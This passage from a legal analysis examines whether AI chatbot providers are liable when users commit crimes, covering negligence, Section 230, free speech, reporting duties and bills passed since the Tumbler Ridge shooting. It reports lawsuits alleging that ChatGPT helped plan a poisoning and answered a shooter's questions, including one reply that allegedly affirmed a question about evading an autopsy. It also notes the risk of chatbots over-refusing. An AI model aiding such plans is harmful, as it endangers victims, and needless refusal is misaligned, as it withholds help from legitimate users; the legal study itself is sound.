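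The North Carolina suit, *Gates v. OpenAI*, began on 5 November 2026, also in a state court in San Francisco. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him as their marriage failed. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports his claims that the chatbot drew up a "personalized plan" and that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. Gates says he became violently ill and, months later, found a handwritten list of substances and doses. According to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April, citing insufficient evidence.

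According to the complaint, she asked ChatGPT about a poisonous plant and said she wanted to protect herself in case her husband used it on her. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". A frightened spouse and a murderous one might both ask that question, but the provider can take care without knowing which she is. A model could tell her to see a doctor and contact the police, which would help her if she were in danger without helping her plan a murder. Gates can therefore argue that the answer was careless even if the question looked innocent.

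His main difficulty is proving that his wife poisoned him. He can still try despite the dropped charges, because the civil standard of proof is lower. But if he fails, he can't show that the chatbot's answers caused his illness. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to the police. Those steps may protect him in future, but they don't resolve his claim about the earlier conversations.

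### Which logs make an attack foreseeable

These suits involve very different warnings. Learned Hand's formula can rank four common patterns, using invented figures. Suppose an attack does $10 million of harm, a staff review prevents one attack in ten (by closing the account, for example), and a police referral prevents four in ten. A review costs $20 in wages and lost privacy. A referral costs $5,000, mostly because the police may arrive at an innocent person's door. A precaution's expected benefit is the chance of an attack, times the share of attacks it prevents, times $10 million.

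| What the company has | Chance of an attack | Benefit of a review (cost $20) | Benefit of a referral (cost $5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dark question | 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $40 |
| Repeated violent fantasy | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| A named target and a date | 1 in 20 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| A warning from the victim | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

On these numbers, a provider can reasonably ignore a single disturbing question. Repeated violent fantasies justify a review but not quite a referral, though a small change in the figures would justify a referral too. The decision debated inside OpenAI about the June posts was probably similarly close, which is one reason to doubt anyone who finds the right answer obvious. A named target with a date justifies both a review and a referral, although the user might still be writing fiction.

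A warning from the victim usually ranks highest because it comes from outside the conversation. The victim usually knows whether the user owns a gun or has been waiting outside her house, and her complaint makes it much less likely that his chats are fiction. But some complaints are vague, and some come from a former partner who wants to get someone into trouble. A chat containing an explicit plan for next Friday is more alarming than a complaint that an ex-boyfriend seems strange. The company can usually check a complaint easily by reading the user's chats.

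The table applies when somebody has seen the material. In a negligence case, the jury judges foreseeability from what the company knew or should have known, so a plan that nobody opened counts against the company only if a reasonable provider would have opened it. A violent fantasy that twelve employees discussed can therefore be better evidence against a provider than a plan with a set date that no one read, even though the plan is far more dangerous. But if the company's own software had flagged the plan and given it a high score, a jury could easily find that somebody should have read it.

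Reading a user's conversation can also help the company. A reviewer who opens an alarming conversation and finds that the user is writing a novel has good reason to think no attack is coming. Even if she is wrong, the company was careless only if a reasonable reviewer would have judged the conversation differently.

A victim who sends a warning to the company expects a person to open it, so a provider that ignores its complaints inbox can hardly say that it had no reason to look there. But if she complains to an integrator that doesn't pass her complaint on, the provider may have the user's plan but never receive her warning.

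Design claims largely avoid the question of who read the log. A plaintiff who says that the model should have refused or ended the conversation is objecting to how the software responded to text it had already processed. That makes the claim attractive in a case like Joshi's, where nothing at OpenAI except ChatGPT handled the messages in time.

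## Immunity for intermediaries and protection for speech

A provider with weak arguments about care and causation may still win, because two defenses do not depend on how careful the provider was. One is a statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The other is the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. Lawmakers and judges developed both with human authors in mind, so it is uncertain how either applies to a chatbot's answers.

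### Section 230 and the source of the words

Prodigy, an early online service, screened its users' messages. In 1995 a New York judge held that this made it the publisher of an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud. CompuServe, a competitor that did not screen messages, had already won a similar case, so services had a legal reason not to screen. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

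Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, which describes a 2026 state ruling, lists three conditions for immunity. The company must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from "another information content provider". Chatbot cases will mostly depend on the third condition. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, as quoted from a data marketplace case in Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026). A text can therefore have two providers, and a service that is one of them has no immunity for it.

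Knowing about harmful content doesn't end a provider's immunity under Section 230. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even though a man had complained to it repeatedly about fake advertisements carrying his telephone number. If Section 230 covered a chatbot's answers, a provider could read a user's criminal plan, let the model keep helping, and still be immune from a civil claim over what the model wrote.

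The argument against immunity is that the model answers a user's question with sentences that nobody had written before. The magazine Reason takes this view, treating the chatbot as the content provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, during Supreme Court arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) interprets his remark to mean that Section 230 probably would not cover generative AI. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner reads it more cautiously, as suggesting that Section 230 may not. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is not binding.

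Providers can argue that a model learned everything from other people's writing and only "remixes" it at the user's request. A Daily Journal article on chatbot defamation, by a lawyer whose firm is suing Google over a chatbot, responds that this argument fails when the information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. The same reasoning applies to an attack plan written for a specific building and day. The remix argument is more plausible for a fact that thousands of websites already carry. Pointing to the user's contribution helps the provider less, because a model that co-wrote the content is still responsible for it "in part".

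Between these positions is the view that immunity depends on how much the model adds. Courts already use a test like this for websites. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and matched them accordingly. A federal appeals court held that the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination and was not immune for that part of its service. It kept its immunity for what users chose to write in an open comments box. Crowell & Moring draws a similar distinction for AI, between neutrally delivering other people's content and transforming it or generating something new. Applied to chatbots, the test would probably give these results:

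| What the model does | Who supplied the harmful part | Is the provider immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a web page word for word | The page's author | Yes |
| Corrects the spelling in a user's threat | The user | Probably |
| Turns a fraudster's idea into a finished message | Both | Probably not |
| Writes a detailed plan from a one-line request | Mostly the model | No |

Dana's bank notice belongs in the third row. She thought of imitating a bank, but the chatbot wrote the sentences that deceived the retired man.

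Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, considered similar facts in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. Investors alleged that swindlers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to produce text and images promoting worthless Chinese shares. Seeborg accepted that the swindlers had inspired the language but held that it was "still the creation of Meta", so Section 230 did not protect the company at that stage (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread advertisements the swindlers wrote. He dismissed *Bouck* too in June because federal securities law bars that kind of state-law claim, an obstacle that would not arise in a suit over a shooting.

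Meta also argued that only software reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg answered that the company chose to automate the review and could not claim ignorance as a result. Goldman objects that the judge never seriously considered when a machine "knows" something. If other judges followed Seeborg, a flag that no employee had opened would expose a provider to much more legal risk in a civil case than it does under the usual rules on corporate knowledge.

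Most chatbot suits have proceeded without a ruling on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts have generally applied ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and defamation. In July 2026, for example, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue his suit against Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge said the early stages of the case depended on ordinary defamation precedents.

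A claim that OpenAI should have called the police may avoid Section 230. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find women to rape and did not warn her. The federal appeals court for California let her sue, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or change anything its users had posted. The ruling binds the judge hearing the Tumbler Ridge suits, although the plaintiffs must still show that OpenAI had a duty to warn.

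In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision because companies will face long and costly lawsuits before they can enforce their immunity. The ruling helps plaintiffs who need a provider's internal messages to make their case, since they can start collecting those messages sooner.

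Section 230 may also recreate the problem in Prodigy's case. Stanford HAI points out that the more a company shapes a model's answers to its own preferences, the harder it is to call them somebody else's content. A provider could therefore weaken its claim to immunity by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. This would discourage such training only if a less carefully trained chatbot would have been immune, which now seems doubtful.

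Integrators have a stronger claim to immunity than providers. If a bank's help desk displays an answer that OpenAI's model generated, the bank can argue that the information came from another company. This argument is weaker if the bank's own instructions to the model produced the harmful part, as the Shanghai court found in the Alien Chat case.

### Federal and state prosecutions

Section 230 does not restrict the enforcement of federal criminal law, but it has no general exception for state crimes and overrides state laws that conflict with it. In 2016 a California judge threw out state pimping charges against executives of the classified-advertising site Backpage because of Section 230, but the statute did not stop the federal prosecution that began in 2018. Congress has since added an exception for some state charges over sex trafficking and prostitution.

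Section 230 could block a state charge from Florida's investigation of OpenAI if the charge were based on ChatGPT's answers to Phoenix Ikner and a court held that those answers were other people's content. It would not block a federal prosecution. A court is more likely to decide that ChatGPT created the answers, but prosecutors would then still have to prove the intent that aiding and abetting requires.

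Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity from civil or criminal liability for what their systems generate. Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it, according to Fortune (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin later introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue developers. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and the act would settle that question.

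### What a chatbot hosts in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act exempts hosting services, which store information that users provide, from both criminal and civil liability. Unlike Section 230, the exemption depends on what the host knows. A host that has actual knowledge of illegal content must act quickly to remove it or block access to keep the exemption. It can also lose the exemption against a claim for damages if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. A European host facing facts like those in *Zeran* would have had to respond to the man's complaints. The Act also forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

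A chatbot provider hosts some content, such as the prompts and files that users save on its servers. If a reviewer finds that a user has uploaded an illegal image, the provider must remove it to keep the exemption for that image. But the user doesn't provide the model's answers. A provider could argue that it stores them at the user's request, as part of the chat history, but a victim would be complaining about the model writing the answer, not the company storing it.

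A regional court in Munich took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the text as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. It held Google responsible even though it described the text as "the result of an algorithm" rather than an expression of anyone's conviction, as quoted in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026).

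### Incitement and the murder manual

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as government action. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that state courts must respect free speech when they award damages. A victim's suit against a provider can therefore fail on constitutional grounds even if the provider was careless.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he was at most calling for illegal action at some indefinite future time.

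The *Brandenburg* test protects most of what a chatbot might write, including encouragement months before an attack. Ikner asked his last questions within hours of the Florida State University shooting, but a factual answer about when a building is busy does not urge anyone to act. The test is a poor fit for such answers because it is about persuasion, and the complaint is that ChatGPT gave practical help.

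Courts have a separate rule for speech that helps someone commit a crime. The best-known case applying it is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), which concerned *Hit Man*, a book Paladin Press sold as a manual for contract killers. A man hired James Perry to kill his disabled son, and in 1993 Perry murdered the eight-year-old boy, the boy's mother and his nurse. According to McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill*, Perry followed at least 20 of the book's instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

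Paladin wanted an early ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever the company had intended. For that argument only, it formally agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that it had helped Perry. The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and dismissed the suit. The appeals court reversed the decision in 1997, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that intentionally gives detailed help to murderers. The parties settled in 1999, before a trial, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book.

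The families' lawyers therefore never had to prove Paladin's intent to a jury. The appeals court said jurors could have found intent even without the stipulation, based on the book's contents and Paladin's marketing. But it also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based only on knowing or foreseeing that readers could misuse information. That warning is a serious problem for the suits against OpenAI, because foreseeability is the basis of a negligence claim.

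### A book or an accomplice?

A chatbot's tailored answer is closer in form to an accomplice's advice, but the company's state of mind is usually closer to a reference-book publisher's. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The federal appeals court for California held that the publisher was not liable, partly because product-liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, and it refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of everything they print. Unlike a publisher, which sells everyone the same text and never learns what a particular reader plans to do, a chatbot receives the user's question, and sometimes the reason for it, before it writes anything.

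Courts have treated individual help differently from general advice. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a man who lectured against the income tax had been convicted of helping people break tax law. Judge Anthony Kennedy held that the jury should have considered whether the First Amendment protected the lectures, but he upheld the convictions for helping particular people with false returns. By that reasoning, a general explanation of how police investigate murders is like the lectures, while adjusting a plan to a named victim's routine is like helping with someone's tax return.

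But Freeman meant to help people file false returns, and Paladin had agreed that it meant to help murderers. OpenAI is not known to have had any similar intent, so if courts require intent before they punish this kind of speech, tailored answers alone would not defeat its First Amendment defense.

Liability may not always require intent. Jay Edelson, a lawyer suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, told McHugh that a person can be responsible for encouraging someone to die. McHugh gives the example of Michelle Carter, who urged her boyfriend to kill himself and received a 15-month prison sentence in Massachusetts. She was convicted of involuntary manslaughter, for which recklessness can be enough in that state, and its highest court rejected her free-speech defense in 2019. Her case better supports a suit over a chatbot that pressed a vulnerable user to act than one over factual answers,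 because Carter knew whom she was addressing and told him to go through with it.

*Weirum*, the radio contest case, helps the plaintiffs more. The California Supreme Court rejected the station's First Amendment defense, saying that free speech does not excuse causing physical injury through words. Later California courts have read the decision narrowly, noting that the station had urged its listeners to race. A judge could therefore apply it to a chatbot that encouraged a shooting but not to one that listed a building's busy hours.

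### Whether chatbot output is speech

These rules matter only if a chatbot's answer is speech in the constitutional sense. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The case settled before the question was resolved. The free-speech group FIRE criticised the ruling as a break with the tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies.

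Two days earlier, a Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. She relied partly on his failure to prove the "actual malice" that the First Amendment requires when a public figure sues for libel. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that she treated the output much like a publisher's speech without deciding whether it was.

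Scholars who think AI output is not speech argue that nobody means anything by it. Navaroli describes a proposal by Stanford law graduates called "speech certainty", under which words count as speech only if the speaker knew what the words were when saying them. ChatGPT's output would not count as OpenAI's speech under this test, because OpenAI doesn't know what ChatGPT will write to a user. But the test could also exclude a novelist's software-generated draft, at least until she reads and adopts it.

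Stanford HAI reports that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson defend protection for AI output because a company may express its own views through how it builds a model, and because users have a right to receive information. They base the users' right on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected.

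A provider is better off relying on its users' right to read a model's answers than claiming the answers as its own speech. If OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers are its own speech, it will have a harder time arguing under Section 230 that they are someone else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithmic recommendations were the company's own expression and so not covered by Section 230. According to Quinn Emanuel, a New York appeals court rejected that approach in 2025. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies raise its users' rights.

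The next ruling may come from Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law before it took effect in August 2026, but Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it. He reasoned that a company facing real and irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Gizmodo reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and put them off until he considers the state's motion to dismiss. His decision is therefore not evidence about whether the images are speech.

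Even if courts decide that AI output is speech, some of it will be unprotected. A researcher at the think tank AEI lists incitement, true threats, obscenity and defamation as categories the First Amendment does not cover, whether or not a computer wrote the words. A free-speech defense would also do little for the provider of an AI agent that sends a payment or breaks into a computer, because the agent is acting rather than speaking.

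### Free speech in the shooting suits

Vandana Joshi, the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, has told the federal court that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT in Deadly Florida State University* reports that her lawyers also argue Section 230 doesn't apply because ChatGPT generates its own text. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's position that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Navaroli says the company has claimed speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker".

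Joshi's emphasis on conduct follows a successful approach in suits against social-media companies. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes how lawyers attacked the design of Meta's and YouTube's apps, rather than the posts on them, and persuaded a California jury in March 2026 that the companies were liable for a young woman's addiction. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents could sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because their claim did not depend on what any message said.

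Joshi's claims are harder to separate from content. If ChatGPT should have refused to tell Ikner when the student union was busiest, the defect is the information it gave him. OpenAI can argue that a rule against such answers would also keep them from students who want to avoid crowds, and that companies afraid of juries would make their chatbots refuse far more than the law requires. Joshi can reply that she wants the fact withheld only from a user whose other messages that morning were as alarming as Ikner's. That restriction is much narrower, but it still depends on what the user and the chatbot wrote.

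The suit also faults OpenAI for not building ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS. The First Amendment is a weaker defense to this claim, because an alert would not have required ChatGPT to change its answers. A legal duty to report users could still discourage people from asking about violence, which would burden their freedom to speak and read, but less directly than censoring the answers would.

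A court order against a user raises the problem more directly. When a judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to cut off a man's access to ChatGPT, the company said the order might violate his First Amendment rights, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media. OpenAI can ban the man itself, because the First Amendment does not restrict private companies.

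In *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, Miller (2026) suggests that the Tumbler Ridge cases could settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. They will not if OpenAI succeeds in moving them to Canada, which has no close equivalent of Section 230 and whose Charter of Rights does not apply directly to lawsuits between private parties. OpenAI would probably face smaller damages there, but it would give up Section 230 and the First Amendment, the two American defenses that could defeat a claim even if it had been careless.

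## What providers must monitor and report

Apart from negligence law, a legislature can impose any of three duties on a provider regarding its users' conversations. A duty to look requires the company to search them for signs of crime. A duty to act requires it to respond to what it finds, for example by closing an account. A duty to report requires it to tell the police or another authority. People often confuse these duties when they discuss Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the user's posts and the company banned her, but it did not report her. No Canadian or American statute required it to look, act or report.

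### Known images and suspected threats

American federal law has a strict reporting duty for crimes against children, mainly child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that actually knows of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline and passes reports to police in the United States and abroad. Providers can be fined only for a knowing and willful failure to report. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one, with higher maximums for repeated violations.

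Under the same statute, providers need not monitor their users or search for the material, but many search anyway. OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The number of users involved is smaller because, as OpenAI explains, several reports can concern the same person and follow-up reports count too. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool, released in November. The statute lets providers decide whether a report contains the whole communication and identifies the user, although Van Dort writes that it must do both. A company can therefore comply with a report that gives the police very little they can use.

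No federal statute requires a provider to report a threat of violence. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids communications companies to give the government the contents of their customers' messages. It makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". Van Dort complains that this only permits a report. If the Act covers chatbots, the exception also limits what providers can report. A vague plan for next year is hardly an emergency, so a provider that sent the police every violent fantasy it found could be breaking the law. Canada's private-sector privacy statute similarly allows disclosure in an emergency without requiring it.

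The European Union's Digital Services Act separates monitoring from reporting more clearly. Article 8 bans general monitoring duties. Article 18 requires a host to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is likely to happen. This rule covers hosting services of every size, although Van Dort describes it as one for large online platforms. Article 18 probably covers the prompts a chatbot provider saves for its users, though no court seems to have decided this.

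Article 18 applies on suspicion, a much lower standard than an emergency, and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. If the Tumbler Ridge user had lived in France, OpenAI might well have had to report her in June 2025, because some employees reportedly read her posts as a sign of real violence. The company could have argued that its leaders had no such suspicion, and Article 18 doesn't say whose suspicion counts when staff disagree.

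In a few countries, individuals have a legal duty to report certain crimes, which would apply to a provider's reviewers. In Germany, a person who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits an offence by not telling the authorities or the intended victim. British law makes it an offence to withhold information, without a reasonable excuse, that one knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. The nearest American offence, misprision of a felony, requires a step to conceal the crime, so a reviewer who reads a plan and says nothing does not commit it.

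Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. It includes a duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency, but no general duty to report threats to life. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots, because the Act did not cover some that talk to only one user at a time.

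### Bills since Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, describes safety requirements for social media and AI chatbot services and a new Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. Chatbot services would have to refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to an appropriate crisis service. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill doesn't define "appropriate", so the crisis service could be the police.

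The bill requires less when it comes to reporting directly to the police. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* explains that services would have to publish a safety plan describing any protocol they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often they use it. A company with no protocol could apparently comply by saying so. The commission could narrow this gap by issuing guidance on when services should contact the police. The guidance wouldn't be binding, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to show due diligence, which is a defence under the bill. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* puts the maximum penalty for a company at C$20 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

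British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the online safety bill could not come soon enough, even though it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Existing Californian law requires their operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. These reports cover the service rather than named users. A further bill, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, would require companion chatbots to detect "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. The chatbot would have to display a warning and a crisis line after one such statement. After another within 72 hours,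 it would have to stop answering until a human moderator had read the statement in context and recorded a decision. The moderator would follow the operator's own policy, which would not necessarily mention the police.

Ohio's House Bill 524 would penalise companies whose models encourage people to harm themselves or others, according to *Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm* (2026). The bill concerns what the model writes, so a company could comply without examining what its users reveal.

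| Law or bill | Must the provider look? | Must it act? | Must it report the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, child sexual abuse material | No | Yes in practice, since keeping the material is a crime | Yes, once it knows |
| US federal law, threats of violence | No | No | No, but it may in an emergency |
| EU Digital Services Act | No general duty | Yes, to keep its exemption from liability | Yes, if it suspects a threat to life or safety |
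| Canada's Bill C-34 | Must assess risks and detect stated intentions to harm | Must refer the user to a crisis service | No, but must disclose any protocol and how often it is used |
| California's crisis-expression bill | Yes | Must warn, then pause the chat | No |

The Canadian and Californian bills would require providers to look for dangerous conversations but let them decide which users to report. The European Act doesn't require providers to look for such conversations, but it does specify which users they must report.

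### OpenAI's threshold and its competitors'

In 2025 OpenAI said it allowed reviewers to report users they judged to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. By April 2026 OpenAI said that it notifies the police of such risks.

OpenAI's test also changed, from credible and imminent planning to a credible and imminent risk. OpenAI must be reading "imminent" loosely, since it says the new test would cover the June account, whose owner attacked eight months later. O'Leary also promised to reassess the automated systems' settings periodically. Those settings may matter more than the reviewers' criteria, because reviewers normally see only what the software flags.

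Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said Sam Altman had agreed to apply the new standard to cases OpenAI had flagged earlier, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman also agreed to a direct point of contact with the RCMP. OpenAI can review old cases only if it still has the conversations.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no list of countries, and no count of arrests or charges. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is a little over two a day, while OpenAI makes about 700 CyberTipline reports a day. Part of the difference is that the law requires CyberTipline reports but not these referrals. Known illegal images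 are also much easier to recognise than real threats.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. In one, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his prompts without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators can't tell which ideas came from him and which from the chatbot. The case shows that a referral can seriously affect a user long before a trial, but not yet that this one prevented a murder.

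The same announcement described milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). The model will also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats contain warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not define those signs. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to including how many referrals it makes by country or how many accounts it bans.

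Less is public about other providers. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two occasions within six weeks on which Anthropic reported a Claude user to the police, and finds no published threshold for either. One report involved a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. A company can assess such a threat more easily than most because it knows the target and where he works. Under its general policy on government requests, Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Like the American statute, this policy permits reports but does not require them.

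In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's software flagged his son's conversations with the Gemini chatbot 38 times in the five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) treats the flags as ample warning. But the flags were for "sensitive content", which could cover many conversations that endanger nobody.

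### Screening a billion users

Any duty to monitor users must account for how few of them plan serious crimes. Suppose that a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence in a given year. If the provider's software flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 planners and about 1,000,000 other people. Despite the low error rate for innocent users, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

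Human reviewers greatly improve on this. If they kept 80% of the correct flags and only 0.5% of the wrong ones, they would refer 720 planners and 5,000 other people to the police, so about one referral in eight would be correct. The other 280 planners would not be referred, 100 because the software missed them and 180 because a reviewer dismissed the flag.

Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 full-time staff. A large provider could easily afford that. The greater harm is that strangers would read the private conversations of a million people who were not planning a crime.

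The provider can set its software to flag more or fewer conversations. The table compares the example above with a stricter and a looser setting, assuming the reviewers perform equally well at all three settings.

| Setting | Planners flagged | Others flagged | Planners referred | Others referred | Referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 100,000 | 480 | 500 | 49% |
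| Middle | 900 | 1,000,000 | 720 | 5,000 | 13% |
| Loose | 950 | 10,000,000 | 760 | 50,000 | 1.5% |

Loosening the setting adds more innocent people per additional planner than the overall average. At the middle setting, the provider refers about seven innocent people for each planner. But compared with the strict setting, it refers 240 more planners and 4,500 more innocent people, or about 19 innocent people for each additional planner. Moving from the middle to the loose setting adds only 40 planners and 45,000 innocent people, or 1,125 for each additional planner.

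These figures make the strict setting look better than it is, because the innocent conversations it still flags are the most alarming ones, and reviewers would probably refer more than 0.5% of them. The loose setting might be even worse than it looks, because people who read ten million flags to find 950 planners will get tired and careless. Some of the planners would never have attacked anyone, so even a correct referral doesn't always save a life.

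The police could handle the middle setting if the referrals were spread evenly. At ten hours each, 5,720 referrals would take about 57,000 hours a year across all the countries where the chatbot is used. Police would spend 50,000 of those hours on people with no plan. The loose setting would take more than 500,000 hours. More seriously, officers who find nothing in seven cases out of eight may stop treating the next one as urgent.

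For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces. They found that officers were overwhelmed by the volume of CyberTipline reports and struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger. Reports of violent conversations would be even harder to sort, because those conversations are usually legal, while most CyberTipline reports concern an image that is illegal in itself.

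The harm to a person wrongly reported depends on what the police do. A phone call may be only embarrassing, but if armed officers arrive expecting a killer, a frightened or mentally ill person could be hurt, a danger Van Dort also raises. Some groups may also be wrongly reported more often than others. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Kitson (2026) reports a warning from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, that biases in training data could lead monitoring software to flag minority groups more often.

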